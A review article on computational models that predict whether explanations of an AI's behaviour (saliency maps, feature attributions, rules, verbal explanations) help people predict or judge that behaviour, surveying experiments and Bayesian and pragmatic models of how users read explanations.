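# Computational models of explanation effectiveness: predicting which explanations help people judge a machine's behaviour

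## What is an effective explanation of a machine's behaviour, and why try to predict it?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A modern image classifier or language model turns an input into an output through far more numerical operations than a person can follow. Researchers therefore build methods that explain the output, using forms such as a picture with some regions marked, a list of scores, a rule or a paragraph of text. They usually test whether an explanation helps the person who receives it (the user, from here on) by running an experiment with human participants. A smaller line of research tries to compute the answer before the experiment or instead of it.

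### One case and a definition

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, ran a typical experiment on ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph of a barn a flagpole, and participants had to say which of the two labels it had chosen. Someone who sees only the photograph is likely to answer "barn", because people tend to expect a classifier to label an image as they would, which the researchers call belief projection. Other participants also saw an explanation, which consisted of a map over the photograph marking the areas that counted most towards the label, and four example images, two of barns and two of flagpoles. The map showed that the weathervane counted for more than the building. A user who notices this has a reason to give the correct answer,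 "flagpole".

Over all the photographs, participants without an explanation predicted the network's label 49.8% of the time, and participants with one 55.0%. That difference of about five points is what effectiveness means here:

effectiveness = performance on a stated task with the explanation − performance on the same task without it

The definition of an effective explanation has to include the task. The map of the barn may help a user predict what ResNet-50 will answer, but it doesn't help the user decide whether the building is a barn, because the user can already see that.

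The overall effect of explanations also depends on how often the network errs. Where the network had made a mistake, explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 32.5% to 44.0%. Where it was right, they lowered the share from 85.3% to 78.9%, presumably because users began to suspect errors that were not there. Overall accuracy rose because the experiment contained twice as many mistakes as correct labels. If both effects stayed the same size but the network erred on only one photograph in ten, the explanations would lower overall accuracy by between four and five percentage points. They would raise it only if the network erred on more than about 36% of photographs, a far higher error rate than most people would accept in a working system.

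Yang and colleagues compared two groups of people. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal instead had each person guess the machine's behaviour, study explanations and guess again. Testing the same person twice keeps differences between people out of the comparison, but practice can affect the second round of guesses, a problem that separate groups avoid.

### Kinds of explanation

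Most experiments on this subject use one of a few formats. The wine figures below are invented for illustration, and the self-explanation paraphrases one in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026).

| Kind | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Marks on the parts of an image that most influenced the output | The weathervane stands out and the barn wall is faint |
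| Feature attribution | A signed score for each input feature, for or against the output | "High quality": alcohol +3, sulphates +1, vinegar taint −2 |
| Feature importance | The same scores with no negative values | "High quality": alcohol 3, sulphates 1, vinegar taint 0 |
| Weights | One multiplier per feature, the same for every case | Score = 2 × alcohol − 3 × vinegar taint |
| Rules | If–then conditions, often drawn as a decision tree | If alcohol is above 11% and vinegar taint is low, then high quality |
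| Self-explanation | A language model's own account, in words, of its answer | The passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one |

The seemingly small difference between attribution and importance has large consequences. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) obtains importance scores by replacing every negative attribution with zero. Vinegar taint, which was evidence against the rating, then gets the same score of zero as a feature that played no part. The attributions come from two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the AI's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

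Weights show a user which features matter more, but only a rule gives the threshold a feature must cross before the output changes. Some experiments comparing the two formats have favoured weights and others have favoured rules. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) concludes from earlier work that neither format is better in general.

### Two ways to test a user's predictions

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described the two tests that most later experiments adapt. In forward simulation, the user receives an input and an explanation and must predict the AI's output, whether or not that output is true, as in the barn case. In counterfactual simulation, the user receives an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal reversed this second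 test by showing users an edited input and asking for the new output, because this version is easier to run at scale. Simulatability is a person's accuracy on such tests when they have the explanation.

In forward simulation, an explanation can give away the answer. LIME's display includes a predicted probability, so a user who sees it for a case can read off the AI's output without learning anything about the AI. Adding up signed scores usually gives the output too. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested users on another. They also balanced the cases the AI got right against those it got wrong, so that users could not score well by always giving the true answer, and required users to make a prediction for every input.

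Most explanations helped little under these conditions. The participants, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, gave more than 2,100 answers across five explanation methods. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points on tabular data (records of named values, such as a person's age and occupation). A method that shows the user a similar known case raised accuracy by about 9.5 points on the counterfactual test. These were the only two statistically significant results among twenty such comparisons, which drew on overlapping answers, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one. The explained round also always came second, so any improvement from practice would have made the explanations look more helpful.

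### Faithfulness, satisfaction and trust

Researchers often report other qualities of an explanation as if they implied effectiveness. The most technical of these is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the AI's output, whether or not anyone understands it. An explanation can identify the right causes and still be useless to its reader. Hong and Roth used one attribution method to find the most influential parts of a passage, and varied only whether they reported single words or whole sentences. Sentences improved predictions of three language models' answers by 10 to 17 percentage points, while single words changed them by about one point at most, in either direction. Another language model made the predictions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people.

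User satisfaction is no better as a substitute. Users in Hase and Bansal's experiment rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the AI's behaviour, but there was no evidence that these ratings predicted which explanations would help on the counterfactual test. A composite of several methods was among the best rated but produced no clear gain. Fluent prose can mislead in the same way. When Hong and Roth had a language model rewrite the attributed evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain shrank to about two points, well below the gain from a stiff template that simply quoted the evidence.

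Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The correlation is reliably above zero but accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. More trust is also not always better. A user who trusts ResNet-50 more because it comes with a map will be worse at noticing that it has mistaken a barn for a flagpole.

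### Why intuition is a poor guide

For a long time, researchers judged explanations largely by intuition. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it", and Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user will find useful. Tests with people remain uncommon. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, could confirm a human study in only 128 of 18,254 papers on the subject, or 0.7%. This figure is a minimum, because they examined only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation" and counted all the others as having no human test. An earlier survey that they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found tests with users in one paper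 out of five.

The broadest evidence on whether explanations improve decisions comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It collected experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI's advice came with an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

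*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as covering 370 studies, but it covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Its evidence on explanations is indirect, because it compares results obtained with and without them across experiments that also differed in task, participants and type of AI. In the comparison with the better partner, 97.7% of the variation was due to something other than sampling error, so some explanations could easily have helped a good deal and others done harm, with no visible difference on average.

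There is now some evidence that explanations work better when people also learn the correct answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers for this kind of feedback and found it in only 10. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both, they tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Feedback probably helps because users learn when to believe the AI and can connect what they learn to its explanations. But none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible.

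### Why anyone would want a prediction

If an explanation's effect depends on the format, the task, the AI's error rate and what the user has had a chance to learn, then someone has to test each combination or find a way to predict the effect. Testing is slow. Bin Rawshan and colleagues needed 340 participants and 27,600 trials to compare weights, rules and a hybrid of the two on two small datasets. The most helpful format differed between the datasets, with weights helping most on wine and rules on mushrooms.

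In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and in each cell a measure of how well the method served the task. Filling every cell would be far too expensive. But with enough cells filled, an algorithm could find hidden similarities between tasks and between methods and use them to estimate the rest, much as a film service estimates a customer's ratings for films they have not seen.

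A newer reason to predict a machine's behaviour is to supervise AI systems. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their outputs. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the case where the model knows more about the task than its judges do. For example, a judge may not be able to tell from reading code whether it will run. Limited attention and shared biases can then cause systematic errors, which training passes on to the model. The agenda also covers people who audit suspicious actions by AI systems, often in unfamiliar code and when nearly everything they review is fine.

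Explanations are an obvious aid for such judges, but their effectiveness is hardest to measure here, because scoring a judge requires someone who knows the right answer. Simulation tests, which ask people to predict the AI's output, avoid this problem because the actual output is always on record. However, predicting an output is a different skill from judging whether it is good. A model of how people misread explanations, tested on tasks with known answers, might also work on tasks without known answers, but this has not been shown.

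### What a model could predict

Two kinds of computational model might predict which explanations help people judge a machine's behaviour. A user model encodes claims about how people reason. For example, the one in *CoAX* simulates a user who recalls past cases, forgets older ones and attends to only a few features. A stand-in is a machine learner that does the user's task but isn't claimed to reason as people do. Hong and Roth used a language model in this way. Either kind of model could have one of three targets.

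The average effect of an explanation method on a task is the easiest prediction target to state, and it is enough for a developer who must choose one method for everybody.

To help decide whether to show a particular explanation, a model has to predict the effect of that explanation rather than the average effect. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) reports a later experiment with ResNet-50 in which saliency maps raised the accuracy of users' predictions by an average of 8 percentage points over 89 images, but lowered it for 33 of them. Forecasting the average gain for every image would have got the direction wrong more than a third of the time.

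The hardest thing to predict is which wrong answer a user will give and the reasoning behind it. One participant in the *CoAX* interviews looked only at the importance scores and ignored the wine's actual values, answering type 1 if vinegar taint scored higher than alcohol and type 2 otherwise. This rule is unreliable because a feature can be equally important when its value is high or low, but with opposite effects on the output. A designer who foresees this mistake can add the direction of each feature's effect to the display or warn users about the mistake. If the designer knows only that accuracy will fall, there is little to do except remove the explanation.

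## What do theories of explanation say, and how do they become models?

A designer who wants to predict how people will misread an explanation needs a theory of how people understand explanations. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several, mostly about one person explaining something to another. Researchers have since turned some of these theories into quantitative models.

### What people expect from an explanation

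Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to see what AI researchers could learn from them. One lesson was that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, and a user who asks why it labelled one picture a spider rather than a beetle. The program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks why another picture is a bee rather than a fly, both have six legs, so the program should instead mention the bee's four wings.

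Explanations are also selective, because people don't want to hear every cause of an event. They pick one or two, and not always the most probable ones. Explanations are social too, because explainers fit what they say to what they think the listener believes. Miller adds that people prefer causes to statistics. Being told that most similar pictures show spiders won't satisfy them unless they also learn why.

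A complete list of feature attributions does badly by these standards because it covers every feature, does not compare the output with a particular alternative, and is the same for every reader.

### Explanation as missing information about causes

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, defined an explanation relative to what the listener already knows. They describe the world as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others, so that one can work out what would have happened if a variable had been different. The listener's knowledge is the set of situations they still consider possible. A fact then explains an event for this listener if:

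- the event happens in every situation the listener considers possible
- the fact is a sufficient cause of the event in every one of those situations where it is true
- no smaller part of the fact would do the same job
- the listener doesn't yet know whether the fact is true.

The second condition separates explanations from causes. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and the listener also considers lightning possible. If either match alone could have burned the forest down, naming one arsonist explains the fire. If the fire needed both matches, each arsonist is still a cause, but only naming both explains the fire.

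Under the fourth condition, the same fact can be an explanation for one person and not for another. Someone who knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos, but not that asbestos causes lung cancer, needs to hear about the medical link, while a doctor who knows the link needs to hear about Mr Johansson's job.

Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations and grade them. For example, "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" explains her tan only if it was sunny there. If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that it was, the explanation should get a goodness of 0.9. This grade depends on the listener's beliefs, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation helps the listener do anything.

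### From a theory to a number

A model of an explanation's effect has to represent what the listener believes beforehand, specify how a message changes those beliefs, and score the result against a goal. Halpern and Pearl's set of possible situations, with probabilities, can represent the listener's initial beliefs. Modellers have taken their accounts of belief change from several theories, including Shepard's law of generalisation, which describes how similarity falls with distance, and instance-based learning, in which people judge a new case by recalling old ones.

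For explanations in words, a common choice is the rational speech act framework, a mathematical theory of conversation. It has three agents:

1. The literal listener rules out every possibility that the message contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.
2. The speaker knows the truth, works out what the literal listener would believe after each message, and favours messages that would leave this listener believing the truth.
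3. The pragmatic listener asks in which situations such a speaker would have chosen this message, and updates on that.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan. The applicant knows that their income counted against them and thinks it equally likely that their credit history did or didn't. Either problem is enough for a refusal, so if both counted, a higher income alone won't get them the loan. The explainer can say "income" or "income and history" and never says anything false.

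To a literal listener, "income" is true either way, so the odds stay even, while "income and history" settles the matter. The speaker picks each message with a probability proportional to the literal listener's resulting belief in the truth, raised to a power called the speaker's rationality. With rationality 1, the numbers are:

| Real reason | Message | Literal listener's belief in the real reason | Speaker's probability of choosing the message |
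|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | "Income" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Income alone | "Income and history" | 0 | 0 |
| Both | "Income" | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Both | "Income and history" | 1 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener who hears "income" applies Bayes' rule:

probability of income alone = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

The message only repeated something the applicant knew, but because the explainer left out history, the applicant's belief that history didn't matter rose from 0.5 to 0.75. The size of this change depends on how reliably the explainer would have mentioned history if it had mattered. With rationality 4, the belief rises to 0.94. At the original rationality, if the longer message takes enough effort to halve its weight in the explainer's choice, the belief reaches only 0.67.

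### Scoring an explanation by what it is for

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, add a goal to this framework. Their listener has a decision to make, and their speaker chooses the message that leads to the best decision, less the cost of producing and understanding it. A "because" statement counts as true only if it names an actual cause. They then define:

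goodness = listener's expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

This has the same form as effectiveness, but uses a calculated reward instead of measured performance. A negative value means that giving no explanation would have been better.

One of their examples has the same structure as the loan. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason but wonders whether his forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. He will apologise for being late either way, but must decide whether to mention the birthday. The right choice earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. When Alice tells him "because you were late", she repeats something he knows, which Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition excludes. But Bob can infer that the birthday didn't matter, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. Without the explanation,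 he could only guess and would average 0 points. If he and Alice both reason perfectly, the explanation leads him to the right choice, so it scores 1.

An explanation's usefulness also differs from the amount of information it gives. In another of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour with a thatched roof wonders whether to replace it. The neighbour considers four possibilities: thatch causes fires, drought causes them, both are needed, or either is enough. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of the four. But keeping the roof is certainly a mistake after the thatch explanation, while there is still a one-in-three chance that it is right after the drought explanation. An explanation improves the decision in this example only if the neighbour is somewhat irrational. Keeping the roof is wrong in three of the four cases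 from the start, so a perfectly rational neighbour would replace it without any explanation.

### How a true explanation can mislead

Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker knows the true causes and wants only to help. A program that generates explanations may leave out causes for other reasons, such as a display that has room for only one.

Suppose the bank's software always prints its highest-scoring reason, which is always income. Among refused applicants, 40% fell short on income alone and 60% on both counts. A user has to predict whether the bank would approve each applicant if their income were high enough and nothing else changed. A user who knows only these percentages should always answer "no", which is right 60% of the time. But if the user treats "income" as if the speaker in the loan example had said it, their belief that the applicant fell short on income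 alone rises from 0.40 to 0.64. They then always answer "yes", and their accuracy falls to 40% even though every explanation was true.

A literal reader would have ignored the omission and kept the original 60%. An easy remedy, based on the model, is therefore to tell users that the software prints only one reason, however many there were. The same problem could arise with feature importance, where a zero can hide evidence against the output. A user who takes zero to mean "this played no part" will then draw a false conclusion, even though the display works as designed.

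### Do people judge explanations by probability?

The listeners modelled so far follow the rules of probability. In *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni tested whether people also follow these rules when they judge explanations of someone's behaviour. The work may also bear on AI, given an argument Miller cites that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and expect the same kind of explanations as for human behaviour.

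In the first experiment, Lori arrives last at a meeting and takes a seat in a row where Alice, Bob and Carol are already sitting. For one of three seating plans, 105 participants rated 13 explanations of her choice, such as "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and far from Carol". Jern and colleagues expected two principles to matter. One was simplicity, meaning fewer reasons. The other was rational support, which is how probable the choice would be if a roughly rational person had those wants and that knowledge. They drew each explanation as a decision network, a diagram that connects what a person knows and wants to what they choose, and combined the principles with Bayes' rule:

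probability of explanation ∝ rational support × simplicity

The resulting probabilities predicted people's average ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.48. Rational support alone did better, at 0.73. The best version, at 0.87, multiplied the two scores without converting them to probabilities. In this version, a seat that suits Lori's wishes doesn't score lower because other seats would have suited them almost as well. The researchers tried it only after the planned version had predicted poorly, but the versions ranked in the same order in a replication with 85 new participants (0.42, 0.74 and 0.85).

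A later experiment used explanations that differed in what a person knew rather than what they wanted. In its scenarios, people had bought tickets for a show without necessarily knowing which stage the clown would be on. Rational support alone predicted the ratings best, with correlations of 0.92 when the ticket-holder liked clowns and 0.86 when they disliked them. Adding simplicity made the predictions worse, so only rational support mattered across the experiments. However, these ratings measured how satisfying people found an explanation, which can differ from how much it helps them.

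### Correcting a mistaken mental model

In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) modelled the explainer. They assumed that people ask "why?" when something surprises them, which suggests a gap or mistake in their mental model of the situation. The explainer infers which gaps or mistakes would make the event surprising. The explainer also considers earlier events that the person didn't ask about, because the person presumably expected them.

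The explainer then compares possible corrections. A correction gains value for making the current event less surprising, and gains somewhat less for preventing surprise at later events. It loses value for its length and for telling the asker things they already know, which can seem condescending.

To test the model, Chandra and colleagues described a small town in which Alice leads Bob to a shop to buy him a snack. She may have to take a detour because a street is closed, a shop is closed, the bank is on strike or she needs cash. At some point Bob asks why they are going this way. The researchers recruited 100 people, excluded five who had failed the comprehension checks, and asked the rest which statements Alice should make. Over 15 scenarios, the full model accounted for 88% of the variation in how often people chose each statement. Versions with one part changed did worse:

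| Version of the model | Variation accounted for (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Assumes Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Ignores Bob's later surprises | 0.81 |
| Replaces the penalty for redundancy with another level of reasoning about the listener | 0.73 |
| Has no penalty for redundancy | 0.51 |

The penalty for redundancy makes the largest difference, adding 0.37, because people are reluctant to state what the listener already knows. Working out Bob's mistake, the central idea of the theory, adds only 0.02 overall, but it matters in some scenarios. In one, Bob says nothing when they turn east and asks only when they turn south. People would rather tell him that Alice has enough cash than that the western shop is closed, presumably because his silence suggests he knows about the shop. Only the version that includes this inference predicts the preference. The researchers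 fitted every version to the answers they were trying to predict, so the fit might be worse on new scenarios. They also measured which explanations people would give, not whether those explanations would have helped Bob.

The same approach can explain a machine's behaviour. In the programming language JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces empty text, which surprises even experts. Chandra and colleagues built a tool that looks for a mistaken version of the language's rules that would lead a programmer to expect a different result, then states the correct rule. They say its answers resemble those people write on programming forums, but don't report whether programmers learn from the tool.

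### Testing whether an explanation leads to better action

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) ran all three steps and then measured what people did. People searched for hidden treasure on a grid-like map. The explainer could see the whole map, but the searcher could see only the area around them.

Their model simulates the searcher in two stages. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, first translates the written explanation into a kind of program, which gives preferred moves and a map of which places are worth heading for. A planning program then uses this guidance to search, with the same limited view as a person. If the guidance fails, for instance by repeatedly leading to dead ends, the program asks for a new translation. After several attempts, the explanation receives a score:

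utility = −α × (average number of new translations) − β × (length of the shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that reached the treasure)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. If no attempt succeeds, the path length is set to the maximum number of steps allowed.

Zhou and colleagues used this score in four experiments. In the first, 50 people each wrote explanations for 24 maps, producing 1,200 explanations averaging 21 words. People wrote longer explanations for mazes with many corridors and dead ends, but the distance to the treasure made no clear difference. The researchers used the score to choose a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map. In the second experiment, another 50 people rated how helpful these 72 explanations were. In the third, 50 people searched without an explanation, and in the fourth, 150 people searched with one explanation per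 map.

Ratings rose by about 18 points with each level of predicted quality, from bad to medium to good. People with an explanation also took 7.7 fewer steps on average than people without one, and each higher level of predicted quality cut another 3.7 steps. The score therefore predicted differences in effectiveness before anyone had searched with the explanations, although the reduction in steps varied from map to map.

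The content of the explanations partly accounts for this. People who received some instructions on how to move took 25 steps on average, compared with 34 for the others. Explanations that gave only the treasure's location had an average rating of 25 points, compared with 62 for those that gave only instructions and 64 for those that gave both. The two-point difference could be due to chance. But on the hard maps, instructions alone became less helpful, while explanations with both remained helpful. A searcher who has lost their place can still head for a described location, such as the top-left corner.

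Zhou and colleagues also compared their score with two simpler ones. One favoured shorter explanations, and the other had the language model choose each move directly, without first writing a program. Neither detectably improved predictions of the ratings beyond what the full score achieved. But the researchers had picked explanations that differed widely on the full score, which gave it an advantage over the other two. They made this comparison only for the ratings, which came from people who could see the whole map, and not for the distance people walked.

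The simulated searcher also differs from a human one. People rated 15 of the explanations as very helpful, but the language model often failed with them. Another 19 worked well for the model but seemed less helpful to people. Those 15 were twice as long and usually counted out steps, and misreading a single step could make the planning program go wrong. A developer who chose explanations by simulation alone would therefore reject some that people find helpful.

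### From human explainers to machines

*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) points out that a user can learn from an omission only if they believe that someone chose the wording for a reason. People may not believe this of a machine. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) showed 40 people sets of three objects with messages attributed to ChatGPT. In one set, the message "red" could refer to a red square or a red circle. The sender could have said "circle" but had no word for "square", so a thoughtful sender who says "red" probably means the square.

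Participants divided 100 points between the objects according to how likely each was. They gave the square, or its equivalent in other sets, an average of 60 points, where a purely literal reading would give 50. In an earlier study with the same task, people gave it 71 points when they thought the sender was an adult and 57 when they thought it was a four-year-old. Yet most participants in the ChatGPT study rated ChatGPT as well able to do the required reasoning. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may doubt a machine's cooperation even when they don't doubt its ability, although they compared groups from separate studies. Someone who reads an explanation literally because of such doubt misses what they could learn from a well-chosen omission, but also can't be misled by an arbitrary one.

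In some settings, people fill in what a machine leaves out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people watched 24 changing readings from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. Half of the participants had a voice assistant, based on the rational speech act framework, that left out details they could supply themselves. It might say "battery low" without naming the drone. The other half had an assistant that described each problem in full, in order, until it ran out of time.

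After an incomplete alert, people's first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for someone relying on the words alone. The readings were also on the screen, so interpreting the message doesn't explain all of that difference. But people were more likely to click first on a reading they had expected to become critical, even after the researchers allowed for its displayed value. Overall, participants with the selective assistant caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for those with the other assistant. The two assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when, so the shorter wording may not have caused this difference. Participants with the selective assistant did not have a more accurate picture of the scene afterwards.

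This experiment met conditions that most explanations of AI do not. The assistant was truthful, participants knew it had received the same briefing, and its estimate of their knowledge was accurate because the researchers controlled what they were told. Das and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of that estimate next, since a real assistant would have to estimate what its user knows and would sometimes be wrong.

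*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) applies the framework to image classifiers, but with machine learners as the listeners. The listeners were more accurate when explanations were written with them in mind than when explanations were written only to be faithful. With a human listener, the words may also mean different things to each side. The bank's software might use "credit history" for the number of recent loan applications, while the applicant takes it to mean missed payments. The applicant would then correct the wrong thing, however cooperative the explainer was. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) simulated pairs whose vocabularies did not quite match, and found that even listeners who reason about the speaker's choices did significantly better when the speaker used explicit, literal language.

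## Can a Bayesian model predict what people conclude from a saliency map?

Models of conversation need messages with meanings, but a saliency map has no words, so the user has to infer what the AI answered. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, by Yang and colleagues, proposes a formula for this inference and compares its predictions with people's guesses about 89 photographs.

### Comparing the AI's map with one's own

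The task was the same as in the barn experiment. One photograph shows a toaster that ResNet-50 took for a quill.

According to the theory, users start from belief projection, so most favour "toaster". They then compare the AI's map with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each label. If it looks more like their quill map than their toaster map, they move towards "quill". Bayes' rule combines the two steps:

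belief in a label = (prior × likelihood for that label) / (sum of prior × likelihood over both labels)

The prior is the user's belief before seeing the map. The likelihood measures how readily the user would have drawn the AI's map to justify the label. Its form comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. Under Shepard's law of generalisation, people extend what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become less alike, and the decline is roughly exponential. For maps, this gives:

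likelihood = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The parameter λ sets how steep the decline is, and it is the only number that the researchers fitted to people's answers. They measured similarity by the cosine formula, where *a* and *b* are the values of the same pixel in the AI's map and the person's map:

similarity = Σ(*a* × *b*) / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

Two maps with the same pattern score 1, and two maps with no overlap score 0.

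With invented numbers for the toaster and λ = 4, the calculation goes as follows:

| Label | Prior | Similarity of the AI's map to the user's map | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Belief after seeing the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Quill | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The map raised the belief in "quill" from one in five to about two in three. With λ = 1, the belief would have risen only to 0.29, and with λ = 10, to 0.97.

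Only the difference between the two similarities matters. The map multiplies the odds by exp(λ × difference), which here is exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. The 2022 formula therefore predicts that a map resembling neither drawing has no effect on the user's belief, just like a map resembling both equally. This prediction is questionable, because a map that highlights an empty corner of the photograph might make a user think that the AI has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues similarly suggested in 2021 that maps helped people spot mistakes in the barn experiment by showing ResNet-50 relying on features that fitted neither category.

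### The experiment

The researchers measured each part of the formula with different people:

- To obtain the prior, 41 people guessed ResNet-50's labels without any explanation. If 80% of them chose "toaster", the prior for "toaster" was 0.8.
- To obtain the drawn maps, 65 people outlined the important region for the true label and 72 did so for the other label. The researchers averaged the outlines for each photograph.
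- To obtain the answers that the formula had to predict, 46 people guessed the labels while looking at the AI's maps.

ResNet-50 had misclassified 59 of the 89 photographs. Without an explanation, 73% of guesses assumed that it had been right, although it was right on only 34% of the photographs. The maps improved people's guesses where it had made a mistake and slightly worsened them where it had not:

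| Correct guesses | AI wrong (59 photographs) | AI right (30 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a map | 33% | 86% |
| With a map | 47% | 83% |
| With a map, as the model predicted | 45% | 84% |

The model had no information about which photographs ResNet-50 got right, so it reproduced this pattern from the prior, the maps and the drawings alone. It also had to account for the 33 photographs on which the maps lowered accuracy. Across all the photographs, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the photographs in exactly the same order as the measured accuracy.

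The researchers also replaced parts of the model to see whether its predictions got worse. They fitted λ to 88 photographs, predicted the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph. All three reduced versions did significantly worse than the full model:

| Reduced version | Increase in mean squared error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the map and uses only the prior | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
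| Adds up the differences between pixels instead of using cosine similarity | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| Replaces the exponential curve with a symmetrical one | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

Only the first comparison clearly supports the theory. The small advantage of cosine similarity isn't evidence that people compare features, because the researchers' cosine formula also runs pixel by pixel. They describe it as a comparison of features, which should be more natural for people than comparing pixels.

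The symmetrical curve is a weak alternative to test against because it gives a similarity of 0.2 the same likelihood as 0.8, and few people would expect users to reason that way. With λ = 1 it becomes flat, so the map has no effect, and in practice it did no better than the prior alone. The comparison suggests that belief increases with similarity. To support Shepard's exponential curve in particular, the model would have to do better with it than with other falling curves, such as a straight line.

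### How much of the 0.86 comes from the prior?

The researchers registered their model and six hypotheses before collecting the data, but the correlation was not one of those hypotheses. It is also easy to overrate, because any model that starts from the measured prior will correlate with the results, even if it predicts the maps' effect badly. If nearly everyone expects "toaster" before seeing a map, many will still answer "toaster" afterwards.

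Yang and colleagues do not report the correlation for the prior alone, but their other figures allow an estimate. Seeing a map raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points across photographs. Together with the spread of accuracy around the averages in the table, this implies a correlation of about 0.8 between accuracy without a map and accuracy with one. The estimate assumes a similar spread in both conditions, and it is an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation, so it is only roughly comparable with 0.86. Even so, the prior seems to account for most of the 0.86.

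The full model looks better when judged by squared error. The prior-only version predicts that the map will change nothing, so its error on each photograph is the change that occurred, and its mean squared error is about 0.08² + 0.17², or 0.035. The full model's error is 0.014 lower, at about 0.021, a reduction of 40%. A typical error falls from about 19 percentage points to 15.

However, a much cruder forecast would do nearly as well. A developer could predict the experiment's average effects, a gain of 14 points for each photograph that the AI got wrong and a loss of 3 points for each one it got right. From the published figures, this rule's squared error works out at about 0.022. The rule has an advantage over the model because it uses the true label and takes its two numbers from the photographs it is scored on. But a developer who tests explanations on labelled photographs would know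 the true labels too.

The model could beat such a rule at choosing between maps of the same photograph, since the rule makes the same forecast for all of them. The experiment could not test this because participants saw only one map per photograph. With several maps per photograph, the prior would be the same for each map, so any success in predicting which one worked best would have to come from the likelihood.

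### The cost of measuring what users would draw

The prior, the drawings and the answers that the model predicted all came from the same 89 photographs. To make a prediction for a new photograph, a developer would need a new group of people to guess its label and two more groups to draw on it. For a single set of maps, showing the maps to people and recording their answers takes less effort. The model saves effort when a developer compares several mapping methods on the same photographs, because the drawings can be reused. With groups of the size used here, using the model would require 137 people to draw, while testing the maps directly would require 46 people for each method, so the saving begins at about three methods.

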